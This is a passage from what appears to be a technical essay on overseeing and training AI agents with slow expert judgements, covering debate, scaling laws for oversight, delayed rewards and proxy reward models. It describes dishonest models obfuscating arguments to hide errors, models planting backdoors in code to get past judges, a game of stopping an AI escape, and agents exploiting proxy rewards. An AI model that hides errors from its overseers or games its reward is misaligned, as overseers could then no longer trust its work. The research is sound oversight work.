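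Checking a long critique can take as much time as the critique saves. Suppose a critic lists 12 faults, two of them real, and each takes 15 minutes to check. An engineer would need three hours to check them all, and would spend two and a half of those on false alarms. She might be tempted to check only the first few. If the critic is nearly always right, she is instead tempted to accept the whole list without reading it, as Yin and colleagues predict.

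A person's stated confidence can help the developer decide which verdicts need more time. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, people were right more often than they expected. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The developer could send less confident verdicts to a full review. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and people became overconfident when they answered exam questions with AI help, so the developer should test it on designs with known faults.

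### Splitting the judgement into parts

Whether the database design suits the hospital depends on several smaller questions, which different people can answer. A clerk can say which dates the reports need, and a technician can say whether the hospital could maintain the system. The engineer then only has to establish what the design stores. PaperBench's rubrics similarly split a large judgment into smaller ones, but people had to write the rubrics.

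In *recursive debate*, a model divides its claim into smaller claims. An opponent challenges one as false, the first model divides that one further, and they continue until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to check. After three rounds of splitting each claim into ten, the whole argument would rest on 1,000 small claims, but the person checks only one. The person can rely on that check if the opponent can find a false claim whenever there is one.

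The *obfuscated arguments* problem is that a model debating a dishonest opponent may be unable to find the mistake in the opponent's argument. The dishonest model can split a false claim into parts so that exactly one is wrong and neither model can feasibly work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a large number is prime. Suppose the dishonest model claims that a number has no factors, and divides the claim into a thousand ranges, with no factor in any of them. The other model can quickly calculate that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor might take longer than the age of the universe. If it picks a range at random, it will be right one time in a thousand.

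An agent could argue similarly that no sequence of actions in the hospital's system lets one patient see another's records, and support the claim with thousands of separate cases. A critic might have good reason to suspect a gap in the argument but be unable to find it. The lost booking date is easier to find, because anyone who moves one appointment will see it.

In the paper's remedy, the opponent estimates the probability that each part is true, so it no longer has to identify the false one. The first model must then pick an estimate to challenge and say whether it is too high or too low. If the first model also can't tell where its own argument fails, it can't reliably win that challenge by hiding the error. The proof assumes, among other things, that the honest side has an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities shift slightly. Some true claims may have no such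 argument.

The contributor's rule for debates over steps is a cruder defence. If the engineer marks down whatever she can't follow, an agent gains little from a thousand-part argument, but it also loses approval for good steps that are hard to explain, like AlphaGo's Move 37.

### When the agent outgrows the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast oversight fails as the judged system gets stronger. They treated oversight as a game between a judge and a model trying to get past it, and gave each a skill rating like those used in chess. The judge's chance of winning is

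1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − judge's rating)/400))

The judge wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind and 9% when it is 400 behind. These ratings measure skill at the particular game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. When AI models played four such games, their results gave the following estimates for a model 400 points above the judge in general ability:

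| Game | The judge's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others only because a judge in a debate can be right half the time by guessing. The backdoor game is the closest to an agent's work. Stronger models won it more often because more of their hidden faults worked as intended, though the working faults were no harder to spot.

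The estimates already assume that oversight uses the best number of stages, with a trusted model judging a slightly stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still. Suppose a judge has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, and both sides improve at the same rate. Against a model 800 points more able, the judge is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four stages of 200 points, each judge is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. All four stages must succeed, so staging raises the overall chance from 9% to only about 33% (0.76⁴).

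Engels and colleagues used simple games, and the models were deceptive only because the researchers instructed them to be, so the percentages don't apply to a hospital database. A developer could measure equivalent percentages for its own reviewers by having increasingly strong models plant faults in database designs and recording how often the engineer finds them with a critic's help.

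## Training on judgements that arrive late

An agent can keep training while it waits for a verdict on its earlier work. If a review takes five days and the developer updates the policy every ten minutes, the policy that did the work is 720 updates old by the time the verdict arrives. Ten minutes is a realistic interval. In *AReaL* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, each training step took about 4 minutes for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 31 minutes for one with 32 billion.

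A late judgement may concern a choice the agent no longer makes. If the agent has already stopped proposing the overwriting design, it learns very little from a low rating of that design, and nobody has judged the design it now prefers. The rating may also be out of date. An engineer who gave a complicated design 0.3 because she doubted the agent could finish it might give it 0.8 once the agent has learned to build such systems.

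Some judgements that arrive late can harm training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies the use of old data in GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek used. It traces training collapses to penalised answers containing a token that the current policy has become much less likely to produce. The harmful updates come from the text after that token, while other old data remains useful. A developer could therefore skip low ratings for designs that the agent now rarely produces.

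### Reweighting old judgements

The standard correction is an *importance weight*, which compares how likely the two policies are to take the judged action after the same history:

weight = π_now(action | history) / π_then(action | history)

Training multiplies the action's part of the update by this weight. Suppose the old policy chose the overwriting design 60% of the time and the design that keeps every change 40% of the time, and the engineer rated them 0.2 and 0.8. The current policy chooses them 15% and 85% of the time. The weights are 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 and 0.85/0.40 = 2.125, so the weighted average rating is

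0.60 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 2.125 × 0.8 = 0.71

This is exactly what the current policy would earn on average. Without the weights, the old verdicts would give 0.44.

The correction works poorly for designs that the old policy rarely proposed. If a design's probability has risen from 1% to 50%, each verdict on it gets a weight of 50, which also magnifies any mistake the engineer made.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weight corrects the choice at step 40 but not the 39 steps before it, which the current policy might have taken differently. To correct those steps as well, the developer has to multiply the weights of all the steps together, and the product soon becomes unstable.

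Suppose the old policy chose between two equally likely actions at every step, and the current policy chooses one of them 60% of the time. Each step's weight is then 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04, and over n steps it is 1.04ⁿ. That is roughly how many old attempts give as precise an estimate as one fresh attempt:

| Steps corrected | Policy shifts from 50% to 55% | Policy shifts from 50% to 60% |
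|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 20 | 129,000 |

Over 300 steps, most of the products are close to zero and a few are enormous, so a handful of attempts determine the whole update. The problem is worse for individual tokens. If the hospital job takes 600,000 tokens and each token's probability shifts by 1% of its value, the figure is about 10²⁶.

A pass-or-fail result for a 300-step job needs the weights for all 300 steps. Approval has an advantage here because the rating of step 40 doesn't depend on steps 41 to 300, so the developer can leave out the weights for those later steps.

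Training systems usually weight each token separately and accept some error. Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error. For a given average drift per token, the limit grows with the square of the trajectory's length, so it is a hundred times higher for an attempt ten times as long. Their method drops a whole attempt if its average drift is too large. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a model for long software tasks with a system that ignores tokens with extreme weights and discards attempts that began under too old a version of the policy. Discarding old data makes sense when a program can grade another attempt for almost nothing, but here each discarded verdict could waste $340 to $800 of an engineer's time.

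### Judging in advance or in rounds

A developer can avoid waiting during training by collecting every judgement beforehand. Fu and colleagues warned that one attempt can take days or weeks to generate and evaluate. They had people guide agents through runs of more than 30 hours. A person checked in occasionally, and software held any advice until the agent had finished its current action, so neither had to wait for the other. The researchers filtered out unreliable actions and trained the model GLM-4.5 on the rest. Its score on a set of AI research tasks rose by more than 50%, and it scored 28% higher than a version trained without human guidance.

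With a fixed dataset, no judgements arrive late, but the policy's behaviour becomes less like the data as it trains. It may start making mistakes that the judges never saw in the original attempts.

The developer can instead work in rounds. The current policy makes a batch of attempts, the engineers judge them, training uses the verdicts, and the updated policy starts the next round. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared these arrangements by training Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of better and worse answers. They varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the answers:

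| Source of the training answers | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on general requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Original model throughout | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Copy refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| Copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Copy refreshed every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Occasional refreshes gave nearly all the benefit of constant ones, which is encouraging for training on slow judgements. However, software graded these answers immediately, and every update used new answers. An engineering team that returns a few hundred verdicts per round would provide enough for only a few updates, unless the developer reused verdicts.

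Rounds also take a long time. If an attempt takes 12 hours, review takes five days and 100 updates take 17 hours, the developer can complete about 13 rounds in twelve weeks. The training machines would be idle for most of that time unless the developer alternated between several projects.

### Training continuously

In *asynchronous* training, some machines generate attempts while others update the policy, and neither group waits for the other. This saves a lot of time. *AReaL* trained its 1.5-billion-parameter model in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours for a version that waited. The cost is that some of the data is old. The researchers set different limits on its age, counted in training steps of several updates each, and tested the resulting models on AIME 2024:

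| Maximum age of data | Ordinary method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always fresh) | 42.0% | – |
| 1 step | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 steps | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 steps | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 steps | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The ordinary method limits how far each update can move from the policy that produced the data, which pulls the model back towards an older version of itself. The corrected method measures that distance from a recent policy instead. With this change, a delay of up to 8 steps did little harm.

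Other systems have different limits. *DORA* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality with data up to three versions old. But it compared how often old and new answers were correct, which doesn't directly show how well a model learns from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing older data slowed early learning, most noticeably at a limit of 8 updates. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO collapsed at a delay of 32 updates. A corrected method remained stable at that delay, and at a delay of 16 it scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh data.

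*Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested the longest delay in these studies, matching the results of fresh data with answers at least 256 updates old. The usual limits on each update were removing many of the tokens the model was uncertain about, which were the ones it learned the most from. Training without the limits worked well at first but eventually collapsed. The paper's method removes only the most extreme tokens, which reduced the share removed from 1.22% to 0.06%.

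Even 256 updates is only about a third of 720, and those experiments used mathematics and coding problems rather than long agent tasks. Hu and colleagues came somewhat closer to agents by training a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a programming tool. Training remained stable for 1,450 updates at a delay of about 8 updates. After 800 updates, a version of their method averaged 67.1% on three tests, compared with 60.3% for GRPO at a delay of about 1.

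The delay a run can tolerate also depends on its learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) refreshed the answer-generating model every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. If this held for much longer delays, which nobody has tested, lengthening the interval from 16 updates to 720 would require a learning rate about 45 times lower.

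Lowering the learning rate too little only postpones the collapse. In the unstable runs, halving the rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse, and some runs improved at first. With a five-day review, the developer wouldn't see a collapse in the verdicts until five days after it began. The developer therefore needs a quicker warning, such as a drop in the share of attempts that pass their tests.

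### How the supply of verdicts limits the delay

The figure of 720 assumes that the developer has some other reward to train on while the engineers work, such as test results or a judge model's scores. If training uses only the engineers' verdicts, it can't run that fast. The age of a verdict, in updates, is then roughly

verdicts awaited / verdicts used per update

Suppose 50 engineers each complete two half-day reviews a day, each verdict comes back after five days, and an update uses 100 verdicts. The developer makes one update a day and is always waiting for about 500 verdicts, so the model has been updated about five times by the time a verdict arrives. *AReaL*'s results suggest that a delay of this size is manageable. However, each update would cost $34,000 to $80,000 in reviews, and fifty days of work would provide only fifty updates.

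A developer who combines slow verdicts with quick rewards has a harder problem, because the quick rewards keep changing the policy while the verdicts are pending. They could pause the quick training until the verdicts arrive, or make fewer and smaller quick updates. They could also reuse the engineer's reasons rather than her score. Her observation that moving an appointment deletes the original date remains true after 720 updates, and someone can check the current agent's design for the same fault. Alternatively, they could train a fast model to imitate the slow evaluator.

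### Slow tasks and slow judging

A verdict can be old because the task took a long time, because the judging did, or both. Li and colleagues divide the age of an attempt into two parts:

total age = average age of its tokens when the attempt ends + updates between then and its use in training

If a 12-hour attempt uses the same version of the policy throughout, the first part is 72 updates. A five-day review adds 720 updates to the second part.

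Some systems reduce the first part by giving the agent new weights during an attempt, so later steps come from a newer policy. With regular refreshes, the average age at the end of the 12-hour attempt would fall from 72 to about 36 updates. Refreshes don't help with slow judging, because each step keeps aging while the engineer reviews it. But approval of a step doesn't depend on later steps, so she can start reviewing step 40 while the agent works on step 41.

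KLong, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce research papers, shows another way to deal with slow tasks. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they stopped attempts after a fixed time, graded whatever the agent had produced, and raised the limit in stages:

| Training stage | Score on reproducing papers |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.9% |
| 2-hour limit | 57.3% |
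| 4-hour limit | 58.7% |
| 6-hour limit | 62.6% |

The agent had also received more training by each later stage, so the longer limits may not explain all of the improvement. Short limits can hide faults that appear only late in a job, and they don't shorten a five-day review.

Because of the fixed limit, most attempts ended at the same time, which overloaded the judge while the machines that generated attempts sat idle. Liu and colleagues started the next attempts while grading was still under way. Human reviewers would also receive most attempts at once, so a developer might stagger the start times.

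Li and colleagues found that a backlog of finished attempts made the data older without speeding up training. They discarded the surplus, starting with attempts that had waited longest or whose earlier text no longer matched the policy's behaviour. In the same amount of time, their method raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 18.7% compared with keeping everything. When experts judge the attempts, it's better to remove the surplus before they review it than after.

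### Which verdicts arrive first

Short attempts finish before long ones, so *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that early training batches can contain too many of them. The model might then learn a false connection between length and reward. In *DORA*, answers that were one model version old had a median of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for fresh ones. The older answers were correct slightly less often, but this gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty.

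Review times could cause a similar bias. An engineer may need only minutes to reject a design that doesn't run, but days to find a lost booking date. If training uses each verdict as soon as it arrives, the first updates will mostly teach the agent to avoid obvious faults. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes choosing batches by length and age, and a developer could also balance them by how long the reviews took.

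DeepSeek's method cannot compare the verdicts in a group until all of them have arrived. If each of 16 reviews has a 90% chance of arriving within five days, there is a 19% chance that all of them will. Hu and colleagues avoid this wait with a method that makes one attempt at each task and subtracts the batch's average reward from each attempt's reward. In a controlled test on mathematics, its accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of a group-based method's. However, a good attempt at an unusually hard hospital job may still score below the batch average.

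### Delay in bandit problems

A *bandit problem* is a simplified setting in which a learner repeatedly chooses from the same actions and receives a reward for each choice. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) shows that delay adds to the regret when each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but can multiply it when the rewards can change in any way over time.

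If delay wastes a fixed number of choices, the loss matters less as learning continues. For example, a learner that makes 720 choices before its first verdict might waste all of them, which would be about 7% of 10,000 choices but less than 0.1% of a million. One way to keep the loss from growing is to store the rewards for each action in a separate queue. An ordinary learning method then draws on the queues as if there were no delay.

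Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) explain in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't readily extend to tasks with many steps. The queues would have to match each reward to the situation and action at each step, which the learner in their setting also finds out late. They still prove that delay only adds a term to the regret, though that term includes the expected delay multiplied by the number of situations, the number of actions and the length of the task.

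With 100 possible situations, 10 actions, 300 steps and a delay of five attempts, that product is 1.5 million. An attempt can lose at most 300 units of reward in the model, so this is equivalent to 5,000 completely failed attempts, before applying the other factors in the formula. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual loss could be much lower. But an agent building a hospital system can meet an almost unlimited number of situations, which makes the limit too high to be useful in practice.

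Regret is also the wrong measure for training in a sandbox, where the developer's main expenses are reviews and computing time. Unlike the learner that Howson and colleagues study, the developer has the full trajectory immediately and waits only for the verdict.

Approval makes the task more like a bandit problem, but the situation at step 40 still depends on the previous 39 steps, and each update can change how the agent takes those steps.

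## Training a cheaper reward model on expert judgements

Suppose the team of 50 engineers writes 3,000 verdicts on database designs in 30 working days, spending half a day on each. A training run might need 100,000 rewards, which would take the same team 1,000 working days and cost $34 million to $80 million. The developer can instead use the 3,000 verdicts to build a *proxy reward model*, a cheap model that imitates an expensive evaluator, and use it to score every design the agent proposes. When the designs stop improving by the engineers' standards, the developer pauses training, has the engineers review a fresh batch, corrects the proxy and resumes training.

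If the engineers judged each design without seeing later steps, the proxy should also read only the record up to step 40. Its score then approximates the engineers' approval, though the approximation may be poor. It was poor for Heath's agent in the camera grid, which seldom finished its task.

The proxy will make mistakes, and the agent will learn to exploit them during training. Suppose most of the designs the engineers liked included a long section on record-keeping. The proxy may learn to reward that section whether or not the design keeps good records, and the agent may then add one to a design that overwrites every date.

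### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means training so hard against an imperfect proxy that true quality falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

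They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and took its square root, d. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d·(α − β·log d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Larger proxies had a smaller β. For *best-of-n* sampling, where the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is used, the formula was d·(α − β·d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

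With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning formula gives this curve:

| Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 1.23 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

Training against this proxy produces the best agent at 2.7, but at 10 the agent is worse than the original. The proxy's own score doesn't show where the peak is, so someone has to pay for expert judgements to find it.

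The formula also predicts that the gain rises by β·d·log k if the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and builds a new proxy from fresh judgements for each. In the example, going to a distance of 4 in one round gives a gain of 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 give 4.00. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They did not test it, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

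### More judgements bring diminishing returns

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies in that study did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Those proxies used GPT-3 models, which had to learn to grade from the comparisons alone. A current model can already grade a database design if the developer describes what to look for, so 2,000 is no longer a minimum.

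Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on the permitted KL divergence, K. In their model, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 30,000 raises √(log M) from 2.83 to 3.21, so spending ten times as much on comparisons yields about 13% more improvement. By the same formula, training should continue until K is about log M, because a smaller K misses some of the improvement that the comparisons make possible and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

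To check the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained much smaller proxies on them. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's best results, and log M alone explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Straight-line growth explained only 57.1%. They picked the best of many ready-made answers rather than training a policy, and they didn't use human preferences. A limit on K calculated for best-of-n sampling won't carry over to reinforcement learning, which, according to Gao and colleagues, uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

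This helps developers with small budgets, but it also suggests that buying more verdicts of the same kind is unlikely to fix a weak proxy. However, each of these verdicts contained only one bit, and an engineer who has spent half a day on a design can provide much more information than that.

### Ye and Benton's two tasks

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested the whole cycle of training, stopping and collecting new feedback. It focused on the case Shlegeris described, in which experts could judge any one output but not all of them. A strong AI model stood in for the expert. A weaker model did the task, and a copy of that model served as the proxy.

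| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training, also the proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in for the expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Output | A 1,000-word story on a given topic | A 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an AI alignment project |
| Training tasks | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points out of 100 | 18 points out of 100 |

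For each piece of work, the expert model wrote a detailed critique and then a score from 0 to 100. The gains in the last row took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, which nobody could buy from people. They define the *performance gap*, and each method's result is the share of this gap that it recovers:

(score with the method − starting score) / (score with expert rewards − starting score)

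A method that raises the stories' scores by 31 points therefore recovers about 80% of the gap. The top of the scale is somewhat arbitrary, because training on expert scores for too long made the outputs repetitive, and Ye and Benton chose by hand when to stop.

They first tried the proxy without any expert feedback, giving it the expert's grading instructions and stopping when the expert's scores began to fall. This recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on research plans. Haiku was evidently a much better grader to begin with. It may also have helped that Haiku and its expert came from the same company and might have similar tastes.

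### Putting the expert's advice in the prompt

The easiest way to correct the proxy is to change its instructions. In the main version of this method, the expert model read ten pieces of work together with its own reviews and the proxy's, then wrote a rubric to bring the proxy's judgements closer to the expert's. An engineer could do the same for database designs by reading ten of the proxy's reviews and writing down the problems they keep missing.

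Rubrics written from the same reviews can differ considerably in quality. The researchers generated 10 to 20 rubrics, tested each on 800 to 960 pieces of work that the expert had scored, and averaged the scores from the three best rubrics. After every 50 updates, they collected another 100 expert judgements to check whether the true quality of the model's work had fallen. If it had, they wrote new rubrics based on the model's latest work.

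On stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert judgements, 50 times fewer than training on expert scores. On research plans, it recovered about 35% with 30 times fewer judgements, which was no better than the 39% that the proxy recovered without feedback. In both tasks, nearly all the improvement came before the first revision of the rubrics. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a further gain from each new proxy, but here the revised proxies soon gave nearly everything a high score or led to over-optimisation again.

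Showing the proxy five complete expert reviews worked worse than giving it a rubric. Giving the proxy separate examples for each of the 500 story topics recovered about 35% of the gap, using around 5,000 judgements, but this did not help with research plans. Another approach left the proxy out and used expert feedback to rewrite the instructions of the model doing the task. With a few hundred to a few thousand judgements, it recovered none of the gap on stories and 25% on plans.

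The main method used most of its expert judgements to check for over-optimisation and choose between rubrics. The rubrics themselves needed only ten reviews each. An engineer can write down her advice with little effort, but testing whether the proxy can follow it takes hundreds of judgements from her colleagues.

### Fine-tuning the proxy on expert reviews

Changing the proxy's weights worked much better. The researchers collected expert reviews of the untrained policy's work and trained the proxy to write the same critiques and scores. They then trained the policy on the proxy's scores for a fixed number of updates, collected expert reviews of the policy's latest work, trained the proxy on those too, and repeated the cycle.

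| Task and version | Expert reviews at the start | Added each round | Updates per round | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

On stories, full recovery took 3 times fewer expert judgements than training on expert scores, and 80% recovery took up to 20 times fewer. On plans, full recovery took 10 times fewer.

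In the ultra-light version, each update used 64 stories, so a round of 500 updates needed 32,000 rewards. The expert supplied 1,500 new reviews per round, or one for every 21 rewards, and roughly 7,500 reviews over the whole run. At the engineers' rates, that many half-day reviews would cost $2.6 million to $6 million and keep the team of 50 busy for 75 working days.

A much smaller starting batch might make a proxy worse. When the researchers trained the story proxy on few reviews, it agreed with the expert less than it had before training. It improved only with more reviews and repeated passes over them. No version of the method worked with a few hundred judgements.

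The later rounds of reviews also made the proxy better at training a model from the start. The researchers retrained the original story model with the proxies from different rounds. The second and third proxies each recovered the full gap, but the first, which had learned only from reviews of the untrained model's work, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later two stayed accurate on stories written after hundreds of updates. A developer who has finished training one agent could therefore reuse the final proxy for the next, at least until the new agent finds mistakes of its own.

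### Critiques and bare scores

Ye and Benton trained another story proxy to predict only the expert's score, to find out how much the written part of a review contributes. It was trained on as many reviews as the heavy version, which had recovered the whole gap. With the scores-only proxy, over-optimisation began within 200 updates in every round. Each new batch of scores corrected the proxy for a while, and then the model learned to exploit another weakness.

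The opposite experiment used the expert's critiques without the scores. The researchers showed the proxy the expert's critique of a story and had it write its own review. They discarded reviews that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to produce the remaining reviews without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the proxy also saw the scores. An engineer who dislikes scoring designs on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore write only a critique.

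A likely reason is that a score of 0.2 could have many explanations. If the designs that overwrite dates also happen to be short, a proxy trained on scores may learn that short designs are bad, and the agent can then raise its reward by padding its designs. The sentence "moving an appointment deletes the original booking date" makes that error much less likely. But the comparison isn't quite fair to scores, because the scores-only proxy gave its number without writing any reasoning first, which may explain part of its weakness.

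*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using human-written critiques. All the reward models in the study wrote a critique of two chatbot answers before choosing the better one. With only two options, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. If it understands the difference in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training on verdicts alone rewards those guesses as much as the verdicts based on understanding. The researchers found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

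They address this by giving the model a reward of 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique match those of a human critique. The bonus raised average accuracy across seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. It made a larger difference when they used the reward models to train chatbots. Four AI judges preferred the chatbot trained with the bonus model in 52% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39%.

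Human critiques cost far more than verdicts, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus where no person had written a critique. The model's accuracy slowly declined if they froze it, as the critiques it had to grade changed, but held up if they kept updating it. The updates compared the new critiques with the existing human ones, so no one had to write more. An engineer's review of a design can likewise be used to check every later review the proxy writes of that design.

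Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, go further and turn each human critique into a list of points that a good review should make. A checking model marks each point as covered (m points), missing (u) or wrong (e), and the review earns

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a good review of the design at step 40 would mention the lost dates, the risk of double bookings and the ease of maintenance. A review that covers the dates, omits double bookings and is wrong about maintenance scores 2/5 = 0.4. A second model learns to list the points a good review would mention for answers that no person has critiqued. Li and colleagues used 12,000 human critiques to improve training on another 48,000 pairs that had only a verdict. One of their two reward models averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 67.4% when trained on verdicts alone.

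They also tried 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques while keeping the 60,000 verdicts the same. Results improved with every increase. A chatbot trained with their 12-billion-parameter reward model followed instructions correctly 87.1% of the time on one test, up from 84.8% before training. Training with the verdict-only reward model instead lowered the figure to 83.7%.

### Choosing which work the expert sees

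When each review takes half a day, the choice of which designs to review seems important. Ye and Benton tried two alternatives to random selection when writing rubrics and examples for the proxy, but neither produced a proxy that agreed better with the expert. One method picked the stories that the proxy scored least consistently when it graded them repeatedly. The other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most.

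Choosing the stories carefully probably made little difference because each prompt used only five or ten reviews and the wording of the rubric mattered so much. Two prompts written from the same stories differed more than the selection methods did on average. The second method also needed the expert to score all the candidates before it chose any, so it could not have saved expert time.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a very different result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that had used 200,000. They trained a chatbot with 9 billion parameters and updated both the chatbot and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each request. The reward model contained 100 small predictors, and the method chose the pair of answers whose ranking they disagreed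 on most.

Part of the saving came from the constant updates, which also helped when the method chose pairs at random. The rest suggests that selecting pairs helps when the proxy is trained on thousands of verdicts rather than given ten in its prompt. The raters were again simulated, this time by a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered at once. Real reviewers would take longer. If they took five days to return each batch of 64 and the chatbot's training paused until then, 20,000 comparisons would take over four years. Asghari and colleagues list agents among the subjects for later work.

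### Predicting whether a proxy will help

A developer would like to know how good a proxy is before spending weeks training against it. The natural test is to have the proxy and the engineers score the same designs and see whether they prefer the same ones. Ye and Benton show why this should work. Take a single task, and let π(y) be the probability that the agent produces output y and R(y) the expert's score for it. The expected expert score is

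J = Σ π(y)·R(y)

If an update changes the probabilities by Δπ(y), the expected score changes by

ΔJ = Σ Δπ(y)·R(y)

Training against the proxy makes an output more likely if its proxy advantage A_proxy(y), here without the division by the standard deviation, is positive. For a small update of size η, a reasonable approximation is

Δπ(y) ≈ η·π(y)·A_proxy(y)

Putting this into the previous line gives

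ΔJ ≈ η · average of [A_proxy(y)·R(y)]

The proxy's advantages average zero, so subtracting the expert's mean score from R(y) changes nothing, and R(y) can become the expert's advantage. The average product of the two advantages is their correlation ρ multiplied by their standard deviations:

ΔJ ≈ η·ρ·σ_proxy·σ_expert

So a small update should improve the work if the correlation is positive and harm it if the correlation is negative. Suppose the agent is equally likely to propose any of four designs:

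| Design | Engineer's score | Proxy's score at first | Proxy's score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, overwrites dates | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D, keeps every change | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At first the proxy is mediocre, with a correlation of 0.55, but an update with η = 1 still raises the engineers' average score from 0.500 to 0.515. The agent then discovers that a confident comment in design A raises the proxy's score for it to 0.9. The proxy's scores for the other three designs stay the same, but the correlation drops to −0.32, and the same kind of update now lowers the average to 0.485.

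In the experiments, the correlation was useful for choosing between proxies of the same kind, such as two rubrics, but less reliable for predicting the effect of training. Training sometimes lowered the expert's scores even when the correlation was positive, and the formula nearly always predicted an improvement, even when scores were falling. The researchers suggest that the formula, an approximation for small steps, misses sudden collapses in quality, such as when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation also falls during training, faster for proxies that are easier to exploit, so a single measurement at the start can mislead.

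Measuring it properly takes around 1,000 expert judgements, or $340,000 to $800,000 of half-day reviews. A developer could hardly afford that in every round.

### Knowing when to stop

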